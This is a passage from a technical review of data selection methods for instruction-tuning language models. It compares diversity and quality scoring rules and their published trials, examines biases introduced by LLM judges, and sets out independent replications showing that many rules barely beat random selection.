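The score runs from 1, when all examples are identical, to $n$, the number of examples, when all are completely dissimilar. Two copies each of two unrelated texts score 2, and three copies of one text plus one unrelated text score about 1.75. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation required generally grows with the cube of $n$, so ten times as many examples can take a thousand times as much computation.

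### NovelSum

Yang, Nan and colleagues designed NovelSum to combine distance with density. It adds up the "novelty" of each example, which is a weighted sum of its distances to the other examples in the set $X$:

$$\mathrm{NovelSum}(X)=\sum_{x_i\in X}\;\sum_{x_j\in X,\,j\neq i}\frac{\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j)}{\pi_i(j)^{\alpha}},\qquad \sigma(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\big(x_j,N_k(x_j)\big)}$$

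Here $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbours of $x_i$, with 1 for the nearest, and $N_k(x_j)$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $x_j$ in the full pool. Dividing by the rank gives close neighbours the most influence. In the set of copied examples, the 99 other copies of each text take the first 99 ranks and contribute nothing, so the score drops.

The density factor $\sigma$ increases distances in crowded parts of the pool. Mathematics and code examples often have similar embeddings even when they teach different things, so without this factor the measure would treat them as nearly redundant. Yang, Nan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, $\beta$ to 0.5 and $K$ to 10.

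The test of NovelSum used 53 datasets of 10,000 examples, most of them made by applying different selection methods to a pool of about 396,000. LLaMA-3-8B was tuned on each dataset, and the measure of performance combined the models' results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which GPT-4 graded answers to open-ended requests. The correlation between NovelSum and performance was 0.97, the average of a linear correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.95. The best of the 11 existing measures reached 0.86, and a variant of the Vendi score reached 0.78. In a test with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets, NovelSum's correlation was 0.90, while facility location's was 0.08, down from 0.77 with LLaMA-3-8B.

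The 0.97 partly reflects which datasets were in the test. Some consisted of copies, in the extreme case a single example repeated 10,000 times, and a measure that scores these low gets a higher correlation. On the combined performance scale, the sets with 100 distinct examples averaged −1.35, while the four established diversity methods fell between 1.05 and 1.32 and random selection from the full pool got 1.20. Distinguishing between the datasets chosen by these methods and by random selection is harder and more useful. NovelSum's high rank correlation suggests that it has some success at this, since a few extreme datasets have less effect on a rank correlation.

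The correlation also depends on the settings. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 it drops to 0.77 on LLaMA, and with $\beta$ at 1 it drops to 0.76 on LLaMA and 0.37 on Qwen. One choice of settings worked well for both models, though, so it doesn't seem to be tuned to just one. The embedding model matters too, and with BERT, an older and smaller language model, the correlation on Qwen was only 0.64.

Yang, Nan and colleagues also built a greedy selection method that adds the most novel example at each step. Training on the data it selected gave an MT-Bench score of 6.47, compared with 6.18 for random selection. They applied no quality filter in any of these experiments, so that differences in quality wouldn't confuse the comparison. A developer therefore can't use the correlation to decide how much quality to give up for more diversity.

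### Quality first, or quality and diversity together

Deita's selection rule, from Liu and colleagues, multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the product. Multiplying favours balanced scores, so an example with scores of 3 and 3 gets 9, while one with 6 and 1 gets 6. The rule then goes down the list and keeps an example only if it differs enough from its nearest neighbour among those already kept, until it reaches the target number of examples.

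The paper states the condition as a distance below 0.9, which would keep near-copies and reject anything new. The intended condition is almost certainly a similarity below 0.9, which is how Yang, Nan and colleagues describe the filter. They set the limit at 0.3 for LLaMA-3-8B embeddings and 0.1 for Qwen embeddings, because the models spread texts out differently. A similarity threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also names the embedding model.

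Deita's filter can reject an example for being too similar to others, but it can't search for examples on missing subjects. If the 6,000 highest-scoring examples are all about programming and differ enough from one another, Deita selects all 6,000. Bukharin and colleagues consider threshold rules like this closer to removing duplicates than to selecting for diversity.

Their own method, QDIT, considers both properties at every step. It adds the example $a$ with the highest value of

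$$f(a\mid A,\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,d(a\mid A)+\alpha\,q(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is a quality rating and $d(a\mid A)$ is how much $a$ would improve the facility location score of the current selection $A$. At $\alpha=1$ the rule selects on quality alone, and at $\alpha=0$ on coverage alone. An $\alpha$ of 0.7 does not mean that quality decides 70% of the choice. The coverage term adds up similarities over the whole pool and shrinks as the selection grows, so the balance also depends on the scales of the two terms and on how far the selection has got.

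Bukharin and colleagues found that the two aims conflict, since selecting on quality alone made the dataset less varied than a random one. They tuned LLaMA-7B on selections from five pools and scored its answers with a reward model. Compared with selecting on quality alone, QDIT raised the average score by 1.5% and the score on the worst-answered tenth of the test instructions by 5.2%. The score on the best-answered tenth hardly changed. The same reward model appears to have rated the training data for four of the pools, but that should have helped the quality-only rule, so it doesn't explain QDIT's lead.

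The results were less consistent when Claude 2 compared the models' answers. On the hardest tenth of instructions, QDIT did worse than selecting by quality alone for one pool and slightly worse than selecting at random for another. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 usually worked best, and 0.1 and 1 were clearly worse.

An example from the QDIT paper suggests why diversity helps with the worst cases. One test instruction was a request for help with making a short video. The data selected for quality alone contained no similar request, and the model trained on it merely repeated the user's requirements. The data selected by QDIT included a request for a short video about nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. Varied data may help largely because it is more likely to contain something close to what users later ask. If so, its value depends on how varied those users'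 requests are.

### Stages and quotas

In MoDS, Du and colleagues combine their reward-model checks for quality and necessity with k-center selection for coverage. They first use k-center selection to pick a starting set from the examples that passed the quality check, based on BERT embeddings of the instructions. They then tune a model on this set, run k-center selection again on the instructions it answers badly, and add the selected examples to the starting set. For their mixture of six sources, they used 1,000 starting examples and 3,000 added ones.

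A rule that weights its indicators can select a very unusual example despite its mediocre quality. In a staged rule, an example that fails the first filter never reaches the second, however unusual it is. Filtering by quality first removes some of the corrupted texts that k-center selection would otherwise choose, but it also removes any kind of request that the reward model scores poorly before coverage is considered.

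Developers can also fix the mix of tasks in advance. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter version to label training examples by broad topic, such as mathematical reasoning, and narrow topic, such as geometry and trigonometry. Mirza and colleagues report that the labels helped filter out low-quality examples, but that Meta gave little detail about the method or how it intended to use the labels.

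Mirza and colleagues' own rule sorts instructions into seven types: mathematics, coding, generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction. It uses different quality scorers for different types. For mathematics, a model rates each step of the solution and the lowest rating becomes the score, since one wrong step invalidates a proof. For coding, a language model judges whether the code works and rewrites it, and code that needs less rewriting scores higher. The rule then multiplies quality by a difficulty score from a separate model, which was trained on how often 18 language models failed on similar tasks.

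Each type then gets a quota. Within a type, the rule groups the examples into as many clusters as the quota has places and takes the best example from each cluster. If a cluster's best example scores below a cut-off, the rule puts quality ahead of variety by discarding the cluster and filling its place with the highest-scoring example left over.

Mirza and colleagues tested whether quotas can repair an unbalanced pool, using one in which two of the seven types supplied nearly all of the 366,000 examples. Their rule restored the balance in its selection of 25,000, while Deita's made the imbalance worse. Yet no rule gave a clearly better model, and random selection was very slightly ahead. They tested only one kind of imbalance, but the result suggests that a more balanced dataset doesn't always produce a better model.

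### Tag trees

Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tags to Trees*, argue that tags like InsTag's are too coarse, because a label such as "Math" covers both matrix decomposition and linear equations. They trained a new tagger to name specific concepts, then grouped the concepts into a tree of increasingly broad topics. In their test on 100 examples, GPT-4.1 judged 82% of the new tagger's tags correct, against 25% of InsTag's. In Lu and colleagues' own evaluation of InsTag, GPT-4 had accepted 96% of the tag assignments, so the two groups applied different standards.

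The rule, called TAGS, weights each example using Deita's two scorers, but takes a weighted average of quality and complexity where Deita takes their product. Each example adds its weight to its concepts and to the topics above them, and some of this weight also passes between neighbouring branches. The rule then raises each node's total to the power 0.85, so repeated examples of the same concept add less and less. Without the exchange between branches, ten examples of weight 1 on ten separate concepts would total 10 at the concept level, compared with about 7.1 if all ten were on the same concept.

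Niu and colleagues selected 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,000, and tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model averaged 63.93 over nine benchmarks, against 60.16 with random selection. The finer tags seem to have mattered more than the tree, because a version with the same tags but no tree reached 63.52.

Using quality alone gave the better average, but giving complexity a weight of 20% gave the best results on difficult reasoning and on some open-ended benchmarks, so a developer who sets this weight also decides which abilities matter most. Niu and colleagues offer a second mode that makes this choice explicit by steering selection towards a chosen mix of concepts. When they took the mix from three benchmarks, results on those benchmarks improved by 4.24% on average.

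### A toy pool

The six examples below are invented, and the budget is two. Quality and difficulty run from 1 to 5.

| | Instruction | Response length (tokens) | Quality | Difficulty | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explain how vaccines work | 400 | 5 | 2 | Health |
| B | Describe the causes of the First World War | 350 | 4 | 3 | History |
| C | Prove that √2 is irrational | 180 | 4 | 5 | Mathematics |
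| D | Find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers and explain why | 90 | 4 | 4 | Mathematics |
| E | Name the capital of Australia | 5 | 5 | 1 | Geography |
| F | Fix a timing bug in a Python program | 120 | 3 | 5 | Coding |

A developer who wants detailed answers keeps the two longest responses, A and B. Another, who trusts the quality ratings, keeps the two examples rated 5, A and E. A third multiplies quality by difficulty and allows one example per topic, roughly as Deita does. This developer keeps C, which scores 20, and F, which scores 15. D scores 16 but is skipped because it is a mathematics example, like C.

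Small changes to the third rule alter its result. Without the topic limit, it selects C and D. A minimum quality of 4 excludes F, so the rule selects C and B. It also selects C and B if the developer groups mathematics and coding under one technical topic, even with no minimum quality.

Weights also change which examples are selected. If the developer keeps the topic limit but replaces the product with a weighted average, equal weights select C and F. A weight of 0.7 on quality selects C and A, and a weight of 0.9 selects A and E. The developer has to choose the weights, and the table doesn't show which pair would train the best model.

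## Trials by the authors of selection rules

Most of the evidence for a selection rule comes from the paper that proposes it. The authors score every example in a pool, tune one model on the top-scoring examples and another on the whole pool with the same settings, and compare the two. The better papers also tune a model on a random subset of the same size as the selected one and try a few earlier rules.

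In the RICo experiments, a model trained on a random 15% of Alpaca beat one trained on the whole dataset, so beating the full pool isn't by itself evidence that an indicator works. One possible reason is that developers usually make a fixed number of passes over the data, so a model trained on a smaller set gets fewer updates. In the seven-billion-parameter AlpaGasus trial, three passes in batches of 128 gave about 216 updates for the selected examples and 1,219 for the full pool. A random subset of the same size as the selected one gives the same number of updates.

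### The trials of 2023 and 2024

For AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated 4.5 or higher. GPT-4 then compared these models' answers with those of models tuned on all 52,002 examples, using 730 instructions from four test sets. The filtered models did better on all four sets, and they also beat models tuned on about 9,000 random examples. Three people compared the filtered and full-data 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won on 63 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

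Using more of the selected data still helped in this trial, although the trial is often taken as support for very small datasets. Models tuned on random draws of 3,000 and 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the model tuned on all of them, and matching the original Alpaca took about 6,000 examples.

Li and colleagues tested IFD by tuning LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD score. They evaluated the model on AlpacaEval, which at the time reported how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. It scored 34.74%, compared with 26.46% for a model tuned on all of Alpaca. Its average on the four benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard was 52.06, compared with 50.21 for the model tuned on all the data.

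The leaderboard gain overstates the benefit of IFD. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 42.65 to 53.92, which more than accounts for the rise in the average, while the score on MMLU fell from 41.73 to 36.51. A model tuned on a random 5% scored 53.52 on ARC, so nearly all of the ARC gain can be had without IFD. The random model's average was 50.61, slightly above the full pool's. IFD therefore beat random selection by 1.45 points, mostly because its model lost less on MMLU than the random model did.

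In the same paper, a model tuned on the 5% of examples with the *lowest* IFD scores averaged 50.77 on the leaderboard, about the same as random selection. Yet human raters preferred the high-IFD model on 87 of 100 instructions and the low-IFD model on only 5. The low-IFD examples include many short edits to sentences, which probably teach a model little about writing a full reply, a skill that a multiple-choice test would hardly measure.

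In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues had GPT-2 select 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca for tuning LLaMA2-7B. GPT-4 judged the results on 218 instructions, and they reported a winning score,

$$\text{winning score}=1+\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

which is 1 when two models are level. Against the full-data model, the GPT-2 selections scored between 1.101 and 1.193, and random selections scored between 0.936 and 0.977. In this trial, then, a smaller dataset was no advantage on its own, and the indicator gets the credit for the lead, at least by GPT-4's standards.

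They also compared GPT-2's selections directly with those of three other scorers. GPT-2 scored 1.028 to 1.174 against ChatGPT's ratings and 1.096 to 1.280 against a reward model, but only 0.761 to 0.927 against IFD computed with LLaMA2-7B itself. A score of 1.028 on this test set means six more wins than losses, so the smallest lead could easily be chance.

The advantage also shrank on Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs the Alpaca instructions with answers written by GPT-4. This pool is better, so a filter has fewer bad answers to remove. The model trained on the selected 5% scored 1.014 against the model trained on the full data, and human raters gave it 49 wins, 5 ties and 46 losses.

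Liu and colleagues' best-known Deita model without preference training was a Mistral-7B tuned on 6,000 examples from the pool of 300,000. It scored 7.22 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 80.78% on AlpacaEval. Zephyr's instruction-tuned version of the same base model, trained on about 200,000 conversations, scored 5.32 and 75.12%. This is good evidence that 6,000 examples can be enough. It is weaker evidence about the complexity and quality scorers, because the two models were also trained on different collections.

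*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested a crude rule, which was to keep the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues applied it to Alpaca and to a pool of 70,000 more elaborate instructions, then tuned LLaMA 2 models and Mistral-7B on the selections. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, acting as judges, consistently preferred these models to ones tuned on LIMA's hand-picked examples or AlpaGasus's filtered ones. The models also stayed competitive on factual benchmarks. The judges' verdicts could mean that length is a good indicator of useful data, or that the judges liked long answers. Zhao and colleagues argued from further tests that a preference for length did not fully explain the results.

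### When similar judges select and grade

The AlpaGasus trial used one OpenAI model, ChatGPT, to choose the data and another, GPT-4, to grade the models. Their criteria overlapped. ChatGPT had marked down some correct answers for lacking detail, and GPT-4's grading prompt explicitly included level of detail as a criterion, along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a judge's grade for an answer is

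$$J=q+b\,s$$

where $q$ is how good the answer really is, $s$ is how strongly it shows a style the judge likes, and $b$ is the weight the judge gives that style. If a judge with similar taste selects the training data, the selected examples will have a higher average $s$. The tuned model imitates them, and its grade goes up by $b$ times the increase in $s$, even when $q$ hasn't changed. A random baseline does not reveal the problem, because random data has no extra $s$. It controls for the size of the dataset but not for a taste that the selector and grader share.

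Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with another prompt, in which they told GPT-4 to ignore length, and the filtered models still won on all four test sets. But they also asked about depth and detail in that prompt, and GPT-4 may not have ignored length as told. They also replaced ChatGPT with Claude 2 as the selector. The model tuned on Claude's selection beat the full-data model on three of the four test sets and clearly beat the model tuned on a random selection. A quirk of OpenAI's models therefore can't be the only explanation, but Claude and GPT-4 may both rate thorough answers highly.

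The human study is the best of these checks, since chance alone would be unlikely to produce 63 wins to 33 losses. But it made the comparison with the full-data model, so we can't tell from it whether people would have preferred ChatGPT's selection to a random one.

Deita is open to the same objection, because its quality scorer learned from ChatGPT's rankings and GPT-4 graded the final models. IFD uses no judge to select data, so it isn't literally circular. But it tends to favour long explanatory answers, and a judge that prefers such answers will also favour models trained on them. Human raters in the IFD trial also preferred its selection to a random one, by 58 wins to 19, with 23 ties. IFD's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from GPT-4's preferences, although people may also prefer longer answers.

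### Length-controlled evaluation

Length is the easiest part of a judge's taste to measure, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to remove it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. It estimates the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to a baseline model $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m\succ b\mid x)=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

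The first two terms stand for the general strength of the two models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how much that difference affects the verdict. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

Suppose two models are equally strong on an instruction of neutral difficulty, but one writes longer answers, which adds 0.8 inside the brackets. The raw prediction is then a 69% win rate for the model with longer answers. Removing the length term lowers this to 50%.

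The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its controlled rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on public votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting for length is only a partial remedy for judge-selected data, because length is only one part of $s$. A preference for bullet points, a confident tone or a closing summary stays in the score. The correction can also remove deserved credit from an answer that is longer because it contains more of what the user needs. Some authors still don't use it. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports its trial's win rates on the original AlpacaEval scale.

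### Newer rules and tests with checkable answers

Benchmarks with checkable answers don't need a judge. Chen and colleagues ran four of these, covering reasoning, reading, coding and general knowledge (MMLU). Models trained on the filtered data beat those trained on random data on all four benchmarks at both model sizes, but the margins were small. The seven-billion-parameter model's lead in coding was one problem out of 164. At both sizes, the filtered model averaged about 0.2 points below the full-data model, mainly because it did worse on MMLU. AlpaGasus's clear win over full Alpaca therefore came from judged answers, and the checkable benchmarks support only its narrower win over random selection.

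The most thorough of the newer trials is in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model to be tuned writes five answers to each instruction, with sampling set to produce variety. The selection rule scores the instruction by how far apart the answers are and by whether they differ in several directions or along a single line. The score does not depend on the response in the dataset. The rule then takes the highest-scoring instructions from each of 1,000 clusters.

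A trial of answer divergence used 10,000 examples selected from each of three pools (Alpaca-GPT4, WizardLM and a collection of step-by-step reasoning) to tune LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five training runs and six benchmarks, with no LLM judge. Answer divergence came first in all six combinations of pool and model. It beat IFD by 0.8 to 3.5 points, Superfiltering by 1.0 to 2.1, and random selection by 2.3 to 6.5.

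The older indicators also beat random selection in most of the trial's combinations, Superfiltering in all six and IFD in five. The table gives the differences in average score for some of these results, alongside the AlpaGasus and IFD papers' own results. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only rows from the same trial are directly comparable.

| Selection rule | Selected data | Model | Against random | Against full pool |
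|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT rating | 9,229 from Alpaca | LLaMA-7B | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| IFD | 5% of Alpaca | LLaMA-7B | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| IFD | 10,000 from Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| IFD | 10,000 from Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.5 | +3.2 |
| Superfiltering | 10,000 from Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| Superfiltering | 10,000 from Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.3 | +4.0 |
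| Answer divergence | 10,000 from Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | +4.8 | +3.7 |
| Answer divergence | 10,000 from Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +2.3 | +5.0 |

On Qwen, random selection beat the full pool by 2.7 points and IFD beat it by 3.2, so most of IFD's apparent gain came from using less data. But on LLaMA3, random selection did worse than the full pool.

Both models were already instruction-tuned before the trial, and the main comparison has no row for the models without the extra training. Some of the differences may therefore reflect which subset least damaged the models' existing skills.

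In *MADS*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record which of a model's artificial neurons respond strongly to each instruction, and build a subset in which every common pattern of strong responses appears at least once. Where several instructions share a pattern, they keep the one with the most patterns overall. With 15% of Alpaca-GPT4, chosen using a three-billion-parameter model, the average change from full-data training was as follows.

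| Selection rule | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MADS | +5.1% | +1.5% |
| InsTag | +0.7% | +1.0% |
| Deita | +0.9% | −2.5% |
| MoDS | −0.3% | −1.6% |
| IFD | −5.7% | −5.4% |

These figures average relative changes, so benchmarks with low scores have a lot of influence. About half of the 5.1% gain comes from one coding benchmark, where the model's score rose from 15.61 to 18.05, or roughly four more problems solved out of 164. The average score over the six benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 46.8. The main comparison has no random subset. Bai and colleagues did test a random set matched to MADS by instruction length, and it also beat the full pool, by 2.3%.

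Jiang and colleagues select examples by a score they call the Model Instruction Weakness Value, or MIWV. For each example, they find the most similar other example in the pool and place it in the prompt as a demonstration. MIWV is the loss on the response with the demonstration minus the loss without it. They keep the examples with the highest values, reasoning that a model that does worse despite a relevant demonstration has a weakness there. A high value can also mean that the pool contained nothing similar, so the demonstration only distracted the model. They accept this because it favours unusual examples. The rule should also tend to reject near-copies, since each makes the other easy to predict.

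LLaMA2-7B tuned on 520 Alpaca examples, 1% of the pool, averaged 56.17 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, against 55.25 when tuned on the full pool. At budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, MIWV's averages were 0.7 to 1.1 points above those in the IFD paper and 0.4 to 1.2 above those in *Superfiltering*, for the same base model and pool. The training set-ups weren't identical, so leads of this size are suggestive at best.

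### Pools, budgets and baselines

Authors choose the data pool on which they test their selection rule, and the rule's advantage can depend on that choice. When Bai and colleagues used MADS to keep 15% of the pool, the gain was 5.1% on Alpaca-GPT4 but 0.3% on WizardLM. In IFD's original paper, the model tuned on the top 10% of WizardLM also did worse on the leaderboard than the model tuned on the full pool, averaging 51.59 against 52.79.

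The amount of data kept also matters. Jiang and colleagues compared their own rule, MIWV, with IFD by using each to select 1% of Alpaca and training LLaMA-7B on the selection. GPT-4 then compared each resulting model with the full-data model on 1,030 instructions. The MIWV model won 448 comparisons and lost 297, while the IFD model won 356 and lost 426. The difference is large, but IFD's designers had suggested keeping 10% of the data.

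Authors also know their own method better than the ones they compare it with. The answer-divergence trial used the default settings for every older rule, but Li and colleagues tried several settings for their own and reported them on the same benchmarks as the main result. With LLaMA3 and Alpaca-GPT4, their rule scored 50.85 with the chosen 1,000 clusters, 46.23 with 500 and 45.91 with 2,000, while random selection scored 46.06. Because the advantage disappeared when the number of clusters doubled, the score at 1,000 may have been due to luck. But answer divergence also came first on the two other pools and with the other model, which is hard to explain by luck on one dataset.

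The earlier rules' scores vary widely between papers. With Alpaca-GPT4 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training on the examples IFD selected gave better results than training on the full pool in the answer-divergence trial, but much worse results in the MADS trial. The MADS trial used fewer examples, a model without prior instruction tuning and different benchmarks. SelectIT, which uses a language model's uncertainty when rating examples, did worse than random selection in all six combinations of the answer-divergence trial, but was the best of the seven earlier rules on Llama-2-7B in the MADS trial.

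At least one comparison looks like a mistake. Jiang and colleagues list winning scores of 0.853, 0.761 and 0.927 for IFD at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, well below the 1.211, 1.178 and 1.234 of their own method, MIWV. The same three IFD figures appear in *Superfiltering* as scores for GPT-2's selections against IFD's, so a number below 1 means that IFD's selections did better. Li and colleagues had reported scores of 1.303, 1.330 and 1.294 against the full-data model for IFD computed with LLaMA2-7B, which are higher than MIWV's at all three budgets.

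## Replications against random selection and on larger pools

Selection rules look less impressive in independent tests. Several groups have compared existing rules with random selection, using the same pool, base model and benchmarks for every rule. One of these groups used a pool about a hundred times the size of Alpaca.

### Six rules on two large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested rules that don't need a stronger outside model to score the data. They selected from OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly generated examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has over 440,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They used each rule to select 10,000 examples for tuning Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with those from five random draws of the same size.

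Four of the rules score examples individually. Two of these, IFD and SelectIT, also appeared in the earlier trials. LESS selects examples that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as a set of assessment examples, and the cross-entropy rule selects the examples with the highest total loss. The other two rules select for diversity. DiverseEvol trains a model on the examples selected so far and adds the examples farthest from them, while ZIP builds a set that a compression program can shrink very little.

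The table gives each rule's average benchmark score minus the mean for the five random draws, calculated from the printed scores. The last row is a length rule that Xia and colleagues added themselves.

| Rule | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
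| Cross-entropy | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Length, within clusters | +0.1 | +3.2 | −0.6 | +2.2 |

The random draws differed from each other by 1.0 to 2.4 points, so a one-point lead could come from a lucky draw. Of the 24 results for the six existing rules, 5 were above the best random draw and 10 were below the worst.

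Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test and found no rule significantly better than random selection (the lowest p-value was 0.30). But the test appears to have ranked scores from different benchmarks together. Qwen2 scores about 68 on MMLU and about 37 on IFEval whichever rule is used to select its data, and differences that large would hide a real advantage of a point or two. The spread of scores across random draws is better evidence of whether a rule beats random selection.

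### Diversity, length and the reasons for failure

Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. They tested this by grouping OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and taking the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool. This improved average performance in six of eight combinations of selection rule and model. The cross-entropy rule gained most, by 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 4.9 on Llama 3. Clustering recovered much of the performance lost by selecting on scores alone, but none of the eight clustered selections beat the average random draw.

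The exception was selection by length, for which Xia and colleagues took long examples from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size. On Llama 3, this beat every random draw and every other rule for both pools, and for WildChat it also beat training on the full pool. The other scores did worse with the same clustering, so clustering can't explain the lead. None of the benchmarks used an LLM judge, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain it either. But on Qwen2, the length rule scored within the range of the random draws. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts, but results from two models are weak evidence for that.

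They also repeated the experiment with 50,000 examples, and the length rule's lead on Llama 3 with WildChat shrank to 1.3 points. Some of the other results at this size are unreliable. For the same model and pool, the printed scores for LESS, IFD and SelectIT are identical to those for 10,000 examples on every benchmark, almost certainly because of a copying error.

The paper gives a separate reason for each failure. The instructions that IFD chose from OpenHermes were very short, averaging 42 tokens. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the high perplexity of short texts, but that doesn't fit the formula well, because a short response also raises the loss in the denominator. A simpler explanation is that a short instruction contains little to help predict the response, so the ratio stays high. The cross-entropy rule sums the loss over all tokens without averaging, so it picks long responses,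 often to simple instructions.

LESS needs examples of the target task. Xia and colleagues wanted a general model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool instead, which defeats most of the method's purpose. They also simplified DiverseEvol to fit it into memory and concede that this may have weakened it.

### Rankings that change with the budget and the benchmark

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2025) used smaller pools but varied the conditions more. They applied four selection rules (IFD, Deita, longest responses, and GPT-3.5 ratings as in AlpaGasus) to Alpaca, Dolly, a reduced FLAN (88,000 examples) and Evol-Instruct (196,000 examples). With budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, they tested more than 60 configurations, all on the original LLaMA-7B.

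Only Deita consistently beat random selection on length-corrected AlpacaEval. The ranking of the other rules depended on how many examples were selected. On Dolly, IFD was the best rule at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a small trial would have misled a developer who then scaled up. Some of this reversal may be chance, since the evaluation used only 300 AlpacaEval instructions. Dolly also has only 15,000 examples, so any two selections of 10,000 share at least half their examples.

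The benchmarks also disagreed. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on the average of a wider group of tasks that included it. The MMLU differences were tiny. With 1,000 examples, models trained on data chosen by three of the rules scored between 34.3% and 35.4% across all four pools, and guessing would score 25%. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were almost unrelated at 1,000 examples and close to negatively related at 10,000, although researchers use both to measure how well a model follows instructions. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full pool was always best.

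One of Diddee and Ippolito's controls is more favourable to the indicators. They removed every example that any of the rules had selected at the largest budget, then drew random subsets from the rest. In most evaluations, these subsets did worse than the sets selected by every one of the rules. The rules must therefore identify something useful, but a random draw from the full pool contains enough of the useful examples to do about as well as a selected set.

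### Growing the pool to millions

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, gathered the source datasets behind Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, without the reductions its developers had made. The pool had 5.8 million examples of mixed quality. They also drew a sample of 200,000 to see how each selection rule's results changed when it had more data to choose from.

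The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks for Llama 2 7B. The models in the first two columns were trained on 10,000 examples, selected separately for each benchmark where the rule allowed it. The models in the last column were trained on a single selection of 326,000 examples. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source dataset. Scores for random selection are means of three runs, and the other scores come from single runs.

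| Rule | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
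| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and both perplexity rules performed worse than random selection throughout, and did worse with the larger pool. RDS+ performed best. It represents each example by an average of the pretrained model's internal activations, with more weight on later tokens, and selects the examples most similar to a small set of queries. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that one variant of a newer embedding method beat RDS+ in all eight comparisons.

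The queries for RDS+ came from the same tasks as the benchmarks, so its success doesn't show that general measures of quality work. When Ivison and colleagues instead used queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average at 326,000 examples was still 50.4. But on the unfiltered Tülu 3 pool with Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ averaged 67.3 using Arena Hard queries, compared with 74.6 for random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ using queries from the benchmarks.

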